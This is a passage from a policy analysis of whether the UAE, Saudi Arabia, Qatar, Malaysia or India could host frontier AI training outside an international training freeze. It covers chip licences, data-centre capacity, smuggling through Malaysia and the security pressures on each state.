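Delay accounts for most of this. In the peacetime model, an Emirati site was worth about $350 million more than an American one. A six-month delay costs about as much, so it alone would cancel that advantage. Insurance would cost less. Using Epoch AI's cost figures, it would be $38 million a year for the first 200 MW and $190 million a year for the full gigawatt.

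Given those figures, a commercial investor might build elsewhere. The extra costs would not deter a government that wanted its own frontier model, since Abu Dhabi could pay them many times over. It would worry more about losing the cluster, because a single successful strike could destroy several billion dollars' worth of chips, and a haven would have no way to replace them.

Six people told Reuters that the government is redesigning the campus with this danger in mind. The original plan put everything on one site of 26 square kilometres. The first phase is going ahead there with some added protection, but the rest will probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials are considering air defences, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and may put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains in the north and north-east. G42 says that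 work is progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details.

The new design would make one very large run harder, because the chips would have to exchange results over long distances. This difficulty would matter much less during a freeze, because a haven could do a run like GPT-6 Astra's at a single 200 MW site. Underground buildings and air defences would protect the chips from the parties to an agreement as well as from Iran. An underground data centre would be harder to sabotage or bomb, and satellite images would reveal less about what it contained.

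### Reasons to join and to stay out

The UAE's strongest reason to stay outside a freeze would be the position it could gain in AI. The government wants AI to help replace oil income, and it has spent years trying to make the country the third centre of AI after the United States and China. If both of them stopped training, 253,000 H100-equivalents in Abu Dhabi might be the largest training cluster in use anywhere, and engineers who could no longer train models at home would be looking for work. Belfield's worry that the UAE would resent restrictions on chips also seems reasonable, given how long it waited to get them.

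However, the UAE could still do much of what it has planned if it joined. The campus is meant largely to run finished models for the country and the wider region. A treaty like the MIRI draft would require monitoring of the chips but would probably let the UAE use them this way and buy more. The UAE would give up training new frontier models, which it has never done and may not intend to do. A looser agreement like Belfield's would restrict it even less, since it could also train models under supervision.

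Staying out of the agreement would put almost all of the UAE's other interests at risk. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the American government could freeze what the UAE has already invested. The American government's monitoring arrangement with G42 would also make it hard for the company to switch to forbidden training unnoticed. G42 could disconnect the monitoring system, but that would alert Washington.

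Defence is probably the greatest constraint. The UAE relies on the United States for troops, weapons and much of its air defence, and the war has shown that Iran can hit data centres in the Gulf. If the UAE defied an American-led freeze, it could lose that protection and also become a target for the parties to the agreement. Breaking with the United States might remove one of Iran's reasons for attacking, since Iran has targeted states that host American forces, but the UAE could hardly rely on that.

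China used to offer an alternative. Fortune (2023) reported that much of G42's work with Chinese companies was in AI research. G42 then removed Huawei's equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in April 2024, and gave Microsoft a board seat and the right to audit its use of American technology. In 2025, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips. Some American officials and members of Congress still doubt that the break is complete, and Just Security notes that the UAE made no visible new concession on China in July 2026.

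CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* treats the country as a test case for how Washington should deal with states that want good relations with both China and the United States. Such states can bargain because each power fears losing them to the other. An agreement that included both powers would remove most of that bargaining power, because neither could supply chips to a state hosting training outside the agreement, and the two could pressure Abu Dhabi together.

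If China left the agreement, the UAE would have a chip supplier again. It could afford a frontier-scale cluster of Huawei's chips, despite their higher cost and power use, and could add them to the Nvidia chips it already had. But it would have to decide whether Chinese chips were worth losing American protection, given that it is within range of Iranian missiles.

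## Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia and Qatar have many of the Emirates' advantages, including oil and gas money, cheap electricity and governments that can act quickly. They also depend on the same American chip companies and American protection. But neither has a finished site like the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. Saudi Arabia has announced far more chips than the United States is known to have licensed, and Qatar has American approval for far more chips than its buildings could hold.

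### What Saudi Arabia has announced

The main Saudi AI company is Humain, which the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched in May 2025. Humain aims to have 3 GW of data centres by 2030, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). For comparison, the Colossus 2 data centre has 1.2 GW.

Humain announced three large deals around the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025. The conversions below count each chip as a Blackwell, worth 2.5 H100s, and use Colossus 2's power per H100-equivalent for the xAI site:

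| Partner | Plan | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips within three years | 1.5 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | A data centre of at least 500 MW | 590,000 |
| Amazon | Up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh | 375,000 |

These plans may overlap, since the xAI site could use some of the 600,000 chips. Many of those chips would also be outside the kingdom. Humain's original May 2025 plan was for several hundred thousand chips in Saudi Arabia over five years, but the new total includes sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*.

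Of these deals, xAI's is the most clearly about frontier training. The partners said in their announcement, which appears in TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025), that the site would help train future Grok models, starting with a cluster of about 18,000 Blackwell chips. A year later, Hancock still wrote about the site in the future tense.

### What it has licensed and installed

Hours after Humain announced the 600,000 chips, the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy up to 35,000, or about 88,000 H100-equivalents. The Middle East Institute, a US think tank, calls the sale modest because a one-gigawatt site needs roughly 500,000 chips, but thinks it created a legal route for much larger sales. The July 2026 rule that freed G42 and the Emirati government from licensing did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs US permission to buy more.

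In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a much smaller plan for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 MW. It starts with Blackwell chips in the last quarter of 2026 and adds the newer Vera Rubin chips in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The total would be 68,000 H100-equivalents if every chip were a Blackwell, or about 99,000 if estimated from the 84 MW figure. It isn't clear whether the 2025 licence covers the Vera Rubin chips.

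The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that an unnamed American customer is to get 50 MW of this capacity. That would leave Humain 34 MW, which could hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips would take a year to repeat the Grok 4 training run.

The clearest evidence of chips already in use comes from TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), which reports that MI355X chips from the American company AMD were serving Humain's customers from a Saudi site by the end of August 2026. The companies did not publish the number of chips. AMD had earlier announced plans with Humain for up to 500 MW of computing capacity over five years.

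### Sites, electricity and money

The largest Saudi campus under construction is at Oxagon, Neom's industrial zone on the Red Sea. In February 2025, Neom and the developer DataVolt planned to have 1.5 GW operating there by 2028. Humain and DataVolt have started work on the first 100 MW, for which MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) gives 2028 as the expected date. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) says operations will begin in phases from late 2027. The full 100 MW would hold about 118,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the cluster behind GPT-6 Astra.

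A Humain project could also be large enough. Humain has expanded a building contract with the Saudi company Al Moammar from 50 MW to 250 MW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, 250 MW would be enough for 294,000 H100-equivalents. If Humain could get the chips and put all of that capacity on one site, it could repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in about 100 days.

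Saudi Arabia has plenty of fuel for power stations but needs to connect its new data centres to the grid. In November 2026, a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). According to Nexithon Technologies, $373 million of this is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections, and $293 million is for GPUs. The grid loan would prepare for up to 1 GW of computers, while the GPU loan covers only about 25 MW. If Humain completes the grid work, it will have finished one of the slowest steps in building a data centre before it has the chips to fill one.

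PIF has also brought in the national oil company, Aramco, to help pay. Aramco bought 49% of Humain in November 2026, leaving PIF with 51%, and is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during the year. At Colossus 2's costs, that cash would pay for a site with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Humain's licence allows. The 600,000-chip plan would cost about $48 billion, of which Aramco's cash and the two loans together would cover 7%.

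Saudi Arabia could presumably find more money for a project it considered vital. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) puts the combined assets of the Gulf's sovereign wealth funds at more than $5 trillion. But that figure includes the Emirates, Qatar and Kuwait, and the Saudi fund, PIF, could not turn all of its share into cash for chips. For a single frontier cluster costing around $8 billion, export licences look like a tighter limit than money.

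### What Humain has trained

Humain's best-known model is ALLaM, an Arabic language model it took over from a government agency. Humain planned to use Nvidia's open Nemotron technology to train its chatbot, Humain Chat, for the world's 400 million Arabic speakers, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *HUMAIN Expands NVIDIA Partnership for AI Infrastructure*.

This work gives Saudi engineers experience with data and post-training, particularly in Arabic, but it provides little evidence of whether they could keep 100,000 chips working on one run. Saudi Arabia educates over half of its AI workers, so it would lose a smaller share of them than the Emirates would if foreigners left. However, few, if any, of its AI workers are likely to have trained a frontier model.

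### Qatar's approval

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund launched Qai, a state AI company newer than Humain, in December 2025. On 23 November 2026, Washington agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, more than eight times the number in Humain's licence. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) allocates up to 100,000 of them to Qai and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar "operated by U.S. companies".

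Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones story, describes the second group of data centres as "owned" by American companies. Under the Commerce Department's broader wording, an American company could operate a building, and perhaps chips, that belong to Qatar. If Qatar owned both, its government could take control by ending a contract, as the Emirati government could at Stargate UAE, but it would have to seize any chips that the American company owned.

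These numbers are upper limits. In early December, *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a blog post by the software company iFynx, found no report of a confirmed sale. The deal also sets conditions on physical and remote access and requires sellers of computing power to check who their customers are. The Commerce Department says it will monitor compliance continuously.

### Qatar's buildings

If all 300,000 chips were Blackwells, they would be equal to 750,000 H100s in computing power and need about 640 MW for the computers alone. Qai's share would need about 210 MW. According to figures Alexander cites, Qatar had 100 MW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2024, about a tenth of the Gulf's total. That included sites under construction, and most of the capacity was for ordinary cloud computing.

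The projects started since then are small. The developer Syntys broke ground on a 20 MW data centre in November 2026, according to MEED's *Syntys breaks ground on 20MW Qatar data centre* (2026). The Qatari operator MEEZA agreed to supply 3.6 MW for cloud and AI work in a deal worth 444 million riyals ($122 million). Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal* presents this as a significant expansion. Current chips using the full 3.6 MW would take nearly two years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

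MEEZA is also building a new data centre for AI under a contract worth over 500 million riyals, or about $137 million, according to Gulf Times' *Estithmar Holding Q.P.S.C Announces Elegancia C&I Awarded Contract* (2026). At Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, and assuming 20% to 30% of that cost is for everything except computing equipment, the contract would pay for about 12 to 18 MW.

Qai is putting its first GPUs in one of MEEZA's existing buildings. Its chief operating officer said that MEEZA had let it install "the most advanced chipset compatible with the data centre infrastructure", according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). The remark suggests that the building limited Qai's choice of chips, since the newest ones need much more power and cooling per rack than most older data centres can provide.

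Qatar is a major gas exporter, so it should be able to fuel a few hundred megawatts of extra generation. It could also build faster than it has so far. If it started a 200 MW site in January 2027 and took eighteen months, as the Emirates did for the first Stargate buildings, it would finish in mid-2028. However, Qai's largest known project is abroad. According to MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026), Qai's joint venture with the investment company Brookfield will provide capital for a site of more than 1 GW in northern England. If Britain joined the agreement, Qatar could not use that site to train AI outside it.

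### What the chips could train

These are the times for a final run at 40% utilisation, assuming that each state receives every chip in the row, has the power for them and can connect them as one cluster:

| Chips | H100-equivalents | 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's licensed chips | 88,000 | 33 days | 165 days | 330 days |
| The same, plus the planned xAI and Amazon sites | 1,050,000 | 3 days | 14 days | 28 days |
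| Qai's share of the Qatar approval | 250,000 | 12 days | 58 days | 116 days |
| All chips in the Qatar approval | 750,000 | 4 days | 19 days | 39 days |

Under a freeze, Humain could complete a frontier-scale training run on its licensed chips, but slowly. Experiments would more than double the time needed for the final run, bringing the total to nearly two years for a model like GPT-6 Astra. If the 18,000 chips for xAI's first cluster came out of the same licence, Humain would have only 17,000 left, and the final run alone would take about 680 days.

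With foreign companies' chips, Saudi Arabia would be about twelve times as capable and Qatar three times as capable. But Saudi Arabia would have to seize a site from Amazon and probably another from SpaceXAI, and neither company is known to have installed chips there on the planned scale. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that Amazon's ordinary cloud region in the kingdom was due to open in 2026. The planned chips are also unlikely to be in one place, so they would be better suited to experiments than to a single large training run.

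The date of an agreement would therefore matter even more than in the Emirates. If the United States joined a freeze in 2027, it could stop most of these chips from leaving the factory. If Qatar used its full approval and put up the buildings, its state company could by 2029 have a cluster as large as the one that trained GPT-6 Astra.

### Customers and protection

Much of the Saudi plan depends on selling computing power to foreign customers. DataVolt wants to export it from a $1 billion data centre at Neom (Martin 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*). Humain's first customer at Oxagon is Nebius, a Dutch cloud company that has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW. The infrastructure fund lending to Humain normally requires a project to have customers under contract or in advanced talks for at least half of its capacity. If Saudi Arabia became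 a haven, it would probably lose its American and European customers, and a secret training project would not replace their payments.

Saudi officials and companies have also turned to using AI in existing industries. In August 2026, Humain and AMD launched a product for businesses that want AI without paying for a huge data centre, according to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom’s AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that the ministry then signed an agreement with Humain to help the kingdom adopt more AI applications. Aramco wants to use Humain's computers in its own operations. Qai likewise says its purpose is to help businesses use AI. An agreement that restricted only new training would not affect most of this business, so neither state would gain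 much commercially by staying out.

Both governments would also risk their security. They rely on American forces and weapons, and Qatar hosts the largest US air base in the region. The chip deals are part of that relationship. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that Humain's deal with Nvidia rests on agreements between the two governments. Qatar's chip approval followed a promise of at least $1.2 trillion in economic exchange with the United States, including Qatari investment there.

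Iran's attacks on data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain make American protection more valuable. Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region had not changed (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), but a supplier's confidence wouldn't protect a haven from attack. Oxagon is on the far side of Saudi Arabia from Iran, while Qatar is just across the Gulf from Iran and has much less room to spread out its sites.

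China could supply alternative chips only if it stayed outside the agreement or left it, and if Huawei had chips to spare. A Huawei cluster matching the one used for GPT-6 Astra would need 525 MW. Saudi Arabia could switch to Huawei chips more easily than Qatar, because its planned gigawatt of grid connections would cover that demand, while Qatar would need about five times the data-centre capacity it had at the end of 2024.

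## Malaysia and the Johor data-centre hub

Malaysia already has more AI computing power than Saudi Arabia or Qatar, and probably more than the United Arab Emirates. Most of it is in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, and foreign companies own or rent most of this capacity. Some of them are Chinese developers that cannot freely buy the best American chips at home, so Johor is the closest existing example of AI training placed where another country's rules have less effect.

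### How Johor became a hub

Singapore is Southeast Asia's digital centre and the landing point for many of the region's undersea internet cables. But it has little land and imports both water and power. Its government imposed a moratorium on new data centres in 2019 and lifted it in 2022, according to Fortune (2025). Companies must now apply for limited amounts of new capacity. DayOne, a Singapore-based data-centre company, won some of this capacity, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore* (2025).

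Developers who could not build in Singapore went to Johor, where land and construction were cheaper and fibre links across the strait gave them access to Singapore's cables. The Reuters report *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (AsiaOne, 2026) puts the investment that the moratorium diverted to Johor at $35 billion. The state's largest technology park, Sedenak, covers 745 acres that once held textile factories, according to Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*.

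A developer that only wants to train a model has less need for good data cables, but it still benefits from the power lines, contractors and technicians that the earlier boom brought to Johor.

### What is running

The property consultancy JLL estimated in July 2026 that projects planned or under construction would raise Johor's capacity eightfold, to 7,000 MW. That implies about 875 MW was already operating. Operating capacity was probably around 1,000 MW by late 2026, since DayOne was finishing several large buildings at the time.

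Other forecasts are lower. The research firm Arizton counts only 6 GW of planned capacity in all of Southeast Asia, with Malaysia in the lead (Stan, 2026, *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*). *Kapasiti pusat data Malaysia dijangka melonjak* (Zulkifli, 2026) reports that capacity in Malaysia as a whole is expected to rise almost fourfold. The forecasters probably differ mainly in how many early-stage projects they include.

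The site that matters most for frontier-scale training is DayOne's campus at Nusajaya. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates its growth as follows, and the last column gives the time for a final run at 40% utilisation:

| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents | GPT-6 Astra run |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 50 MW | 34,000 | 850 days |
| January 2026 | 240 MW | 282,000 | 103 days |
| October 2026 | 473 MW | 584,000 | 50 days |

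Nusajaya has about 40% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and more than twice the capacity Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to have. DayOne began clearing the land in June 2023, so the campus took 40 months to reach its present size.

The October figure is less certain than the others. Epoch AI's latest satellite image dates from March 2026, and in early April the last four buildings still had some construction work around the edges. Epoch AI assumed that construction would take three more months and that the site would reach full capacity three months after that. It also inferred the chip count, so some of the new buildings could be partly empty. Even if all four were, the other six would hold more computing power than the cluster behind GPT-6 Astra.

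It is also unclear whether a single customer could use the whole campus for one training run. Epoch AI treats neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, but says they "may or may not be networked together". Several tenants may be renting separate buildings, each with its own network.

DayOne has a second AI site in Johor, at Kempas. In January 2026, the company reported 390 MW in service across the two sites. Epoch AI attributes the vast majority of that to Nusajaya, including three older buildings that it leaves out of the table's figures. Kempas was therefore still small at the start of the year.

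### Who owns the chips

DayOne began as the overseas arm of the Chinese data-centre company GDS and is now based in Singapore. Epoch AI lists the owner of Nusajaya's chips as unknown, but judging by the size of DayOne's loans, the tenants probably bought most of them. In October 2026, seven banks lent DayOne another $3.67 billion for Johor, doubling the total to 30 billion ringgit, or about $7.3 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). Epoch AI puts the cost of Nusajaya at $17.9 billion. If computing equipment makes up 70% to 80% of that, as in the Carnegie model, the loans could pay for the buildings, power and cooling but not for the chips.

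Many of the companies that have invested in Johor are American, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, or Chinese, including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. The main Malaysian competitor is YTL Power, which opened a data centre with Nvidia's GB200 chips in October 2025. Its customers include large foreign cloud companies, according to w.media's *YTL Power completes Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor* (2025). The data centre is part of a planned 600 MW park at Kulai (EdgeProp's *YTL Power completes first Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor*).

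Malaysia is therefore in a weaker position than Abu Dhabi, which could probably take over Stargate UAE just by ending OpenAI's tenancy. The Malaysian government would have to seize most of Johor's chips from foreign companies, some American and some Chinese.

### Chinese companies that train in Malaysia

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data for building AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres. They planned to take the finished models back to China. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Malaysia's trade ministry was looking into the case.

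The engineers may not have broken any American rule. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese customers could generally still rent such chips abroad. Epoch AI therefore leaves rented chips out of its estimate of smuggling. The US government has since made stronger claims about the legality of some of these arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

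It isn't clear how much of Johor's capacity Chinese developers have used for training. Some of that capacity runs apps and finished models for users in the region. *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that researchers detected traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but the developers could have rented those chips abroad or used smuggled ones in China.

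The Chinese tenants show that training is easy to move. They kept their companies and most of their staff at home and moved only the computation, even though the chips were subject to export controls by a country that wanted to slow the tenants down. Washington took four years to restrict the practice because its rules had covered where chips went and who bought them, but not who used them remotely. An agreement like Belfield's, which relies mainly on controlling chip sales, could leave a similar gap. The MIRI draft would be less exposed because it bans the training itself.

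Chinese developers could train models in Johor without objection from their own government, then go home and sell them openly. Developers in a haven outside an international agreement would have neither advantage. If China joined a freeze, it would have to stop its companies from training in Johor, and engineers who trained there anyway would face punishment when they returned.

### The missing servers

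Chips can also leave Malaysia after they arrive. In September 2026, Epoch AI published Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, which compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The $3.2 billion gap is what one would expect if exporters had hidden the shipments from Malaysian officials. Chinese importers would have less reason to hide them, because the restrictions on the chips were mostly American.

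Some of the gap could have an innocent explanation. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. If a factory in Malaysia assembled a server and sent it to China through Singapore, China could record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded it as an export to Singapore. Customs categories for servers also include many machines without AI chips. The records are consistent with smuggling on this scale but do not prove it.

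Other evidence makes smuggling more plausible. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that is reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of this hardware between 2022 and 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported, but it does not establish where the other chips are.

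If the whole $3.2 billion trade gap was spent on AI servers at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, it would have bought around 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 15% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025, and about a sixth of the capacity at Nusajaya. A Chinese company could therefore have gained more computing power by renting a large part of Nusajaya than the trade gap might represent.

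Legal imports were also very large. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The category includes laptops as well as AI servers, but the increase coincided with the boom in Johor. Much of this equipment probably stayed in Malaysia.

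### Malaysian permits and American licences

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for every export, trans-shipment or transit of US-made high-performance chips (Free Malaysia Today, *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling*, 2025). It introduced the rule under American pressure. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million, or about US$13 million (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure, reported in October.

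Together the two shipments were worth less than 1% of the gap in the trade data. Officials may be missing most of the smuggling, or the permit rule may have deterred much of it. The trade data can't show which explanation is right, because the rule was in force for only about the last quarter of the period.

The permits apply to chips that cross the border, so a Chinese company can rent chips in Johor without a permit. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) argued that Malaysia would probably have to widen its Strategic Trade Act, or write new law, to cover rented computing power and training on local servers. It also recommended that data-centre operators verify their clients' identities. Malaysia would need similar powers to enforce a training limit if it joined an agreement.

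The United States acted first. The November 2026 rule that restricts Chinese customers' remote use of AI chips also adds a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets these terms for Malaysia:

| Who would use or receive the chips | Position since 19 November 2026 |
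|---|---|
| A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States | No licence under the new Malaysian requirement, if the seller reports the sale |
| A Malaysian company or any other foreign one, such as YTL or DayOne | Licence needed |
| A data centre that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power | Licence needed, whoever owns the data centre |
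| A data centre that already did so before the rule | Licence needed by mid-February 2027 to continue |

The restriction on Chinese customers does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts on a social network. ByteDance could therefore keep using chips in Johor for TikTok's recommendations, but could train a large language model there only in a licensed data centre.

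A data centre that ignores the February deadline faces "future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that wants to keep growing, but it would mean little to a haven that had already lost its chip supply. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot import chips for a permitted customer and then rent them to a Chinese developer without a licence.

Companies that wanted to build in Malaysia became cautious before the rule took effect. Bankers said in mid-November that about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). American companies can still bring in chips fairly easily, so they may own a growing share of Johor's computing power.

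### Electricity, water and local opposition

Malaysia's grid already supports a frontier-scale cluster at Nusajaya, but it may not support everything developers have planned. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to use about 40% of Johor's electricity by 2035 (Hsiao, 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*). Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50 MW data centre can use as much electricity as 22,000 households and as much water as 2,200. At that rate, Nusajaya's 473 MW would use as much electricity as more than 200,000 households.

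Officials have become more selective about data-centre projects. Johor began vetting projects more strictly in 2024, and new ones must now show where their electricity will come from. In late 2025, the state banned two types of data centre that could each use up to 50 million litres of water a day. In February 2026, residents in the south of the state protested against a data-centre complex, the first such protest in Malaysia. Selangor, the richest state, has not banned any type of project but requires 30% local content in areas such as cooling systems and chip design.

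TechNode Global goes further, referring to a national moratorium on data centres, but some large projects are still getting approval. The Singaporean company Empyrion Digital obtained approval for a 200 MW campus in Johor, with 145 MW of power available from September 2026 at the earliest, according to w.media's *Empyrion Digital launches 200MW data center in Johor*. If cooling and other overhead add 30% to the computers' power use, 145 MW would support about 130,000 H100-equivalents, which would need around seven months to repeat the GPT-6 Astra training run.

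These limits would matter mainly if Malaysia tried to keep up with advancing frontier AI. Under a freeze, the country could use buildings that already have power and cooling, and the government could take any extra electricity from other data centres.

### Whether Malaysia could be more than a landlord

No Malaysian company or laboratory is known to have trained a model near the frontier. YTL has developed a Malay-language model called ILMU, and its staff have experience running Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but coordinating 100,000 chips on one training run is far harder. Malaysia also lacks wealth funds as large as the Gulf states', so it would have more difficulty than they would hiring experienced engineers from abroad.

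If the Malaysian government seized Nusajaya, it would anger the owners of the chips, possibly both American and Chinese companies, and would still need an AI developer.

More plausibly, a foreign tenant could defy its own government and stay. The tenant would already have chips, software, data and engineers who knew the cluster, so Malaysia would mainly have to protect the tenant and supply electricity. At 584,000 H100-equivalents, even a tenant with half the campus could repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in about 100 days. But a large company would risk its business at home and in every other member state. A small group of rebellious engineers would be more willing to take the risk, but they would need Malaysia's government to seize the chips for them.

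The government would have little reason to agree. It has courted data centres for investment and jobs. Pacific Forum, a US research institute, describes Malaysia as a "compute neutral" because it hosts both American and Chinese technology companies. If the United States and China joined an agreement, supporting a rebel developer would put Malaysia in conflict with both. The November rule already allows the United States to consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls. Malaysia has so far responded to American pressure with permits, seizures and promises of cooperation, so it seems more likely to join a freeze or enforce one informally than to become a haven.

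The greatest danger in Johor would therefore be secret violations of the agreement. A tenant could claim to be running finished models while training a new one, and a government with no inspectors inside the building might not notice. This could happen under Malaysia's present laws even if its leaders never decided to host forbidden training.

Malaysia's neighbours each have some of what it lacks, but none has as much computing power available for a haven. Indonesia's Batam island, close to Singapore, has an Oracle site with 84,000 H100-equivalents and 72 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam*. The site would need nearly a year for the GPT-6 Astra run, and its owner is American. Thailand is attracting more interest as Malaysia tightens its scrutiny, and larger campuses are under construction there, but it is at an earlier stage. Singapore has the strongest workforce of the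 four and much more money than its size suggests, but very little room for new data centres. It accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's billing but only 1% to 2% of shipments, according to Fortune (2025), so most of the chips bought through Singapore went elsewhere. Singaporean engineers could run a cluster in Johor from across the strait, so the two countries together would be a much stronger host than either alone. But Singapore depends on its reputation as a place to do business, and its government responded to the November rule by saying it does not condone companies using their links to the city to break other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

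## India

India has nuclear weapons and does not rely on foreign troops for its defence, so it could defy an agreement with less fear than Malaysia or the Gulf states. It has also refused for more than half a century to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which Belfield bases the Secure Chips Agreement. But India imports its AI chips and has too few in any one place for a frontier-scale training run. The largest Indian-owned cluster known to be under construction would need about eighteen months to repeat the GPT-6 Astra training run.

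### The government's pool of chips

The Indian government's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.1 billion. Companies bid to supply GPUs, which the mission does not own, and the government subsidises the hours that start-ups, universities and researchers use. According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), fourteen companies have won bids, including Reliance's Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta.

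The size of the GPU pool is uncertain. The official count in March 2026 was 38,231 (*IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem*, 2026). A month earlier, the technology minister had promised another 20,000 within weeks (Press Information Bureau, *India’s AI Moment*, 2026). An undated report, *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, puts the total at 62,000 and the eventual target at 200,000. But in November the government's Digital India website still listed "more than 38 thousand", so the higher figure may include chips that the government has approved but suppliers have not delivered. In June 2025, suppliers had installed only about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved GPUs (Outlook Business, *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*).

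More than two-thirds of the 18,693 GPUs in the first bidding round were H100s. The pool also includes chips from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, and some of the Amazon and Google chips may be in those companies' own data centres. If the chips are on average about as fast as an H100, 38,231 of them could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 76 days, or the GPT-6 Astra run in about two years. They would all have to be in one cluster, but they are spread among more than a dozen suppliers.

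Indian customers are not using all of these chips. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October 2026. By August, the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects (ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026)), about ten days' use of the whole pool, though the teams building large models appear to have separate allocations. Because of the low uptake, the government is likely to encourage suppliers to rent the chips to customers anywhere in the world. In a new round for 10,000 more GPUs, it will buy five years of computing time in advance.

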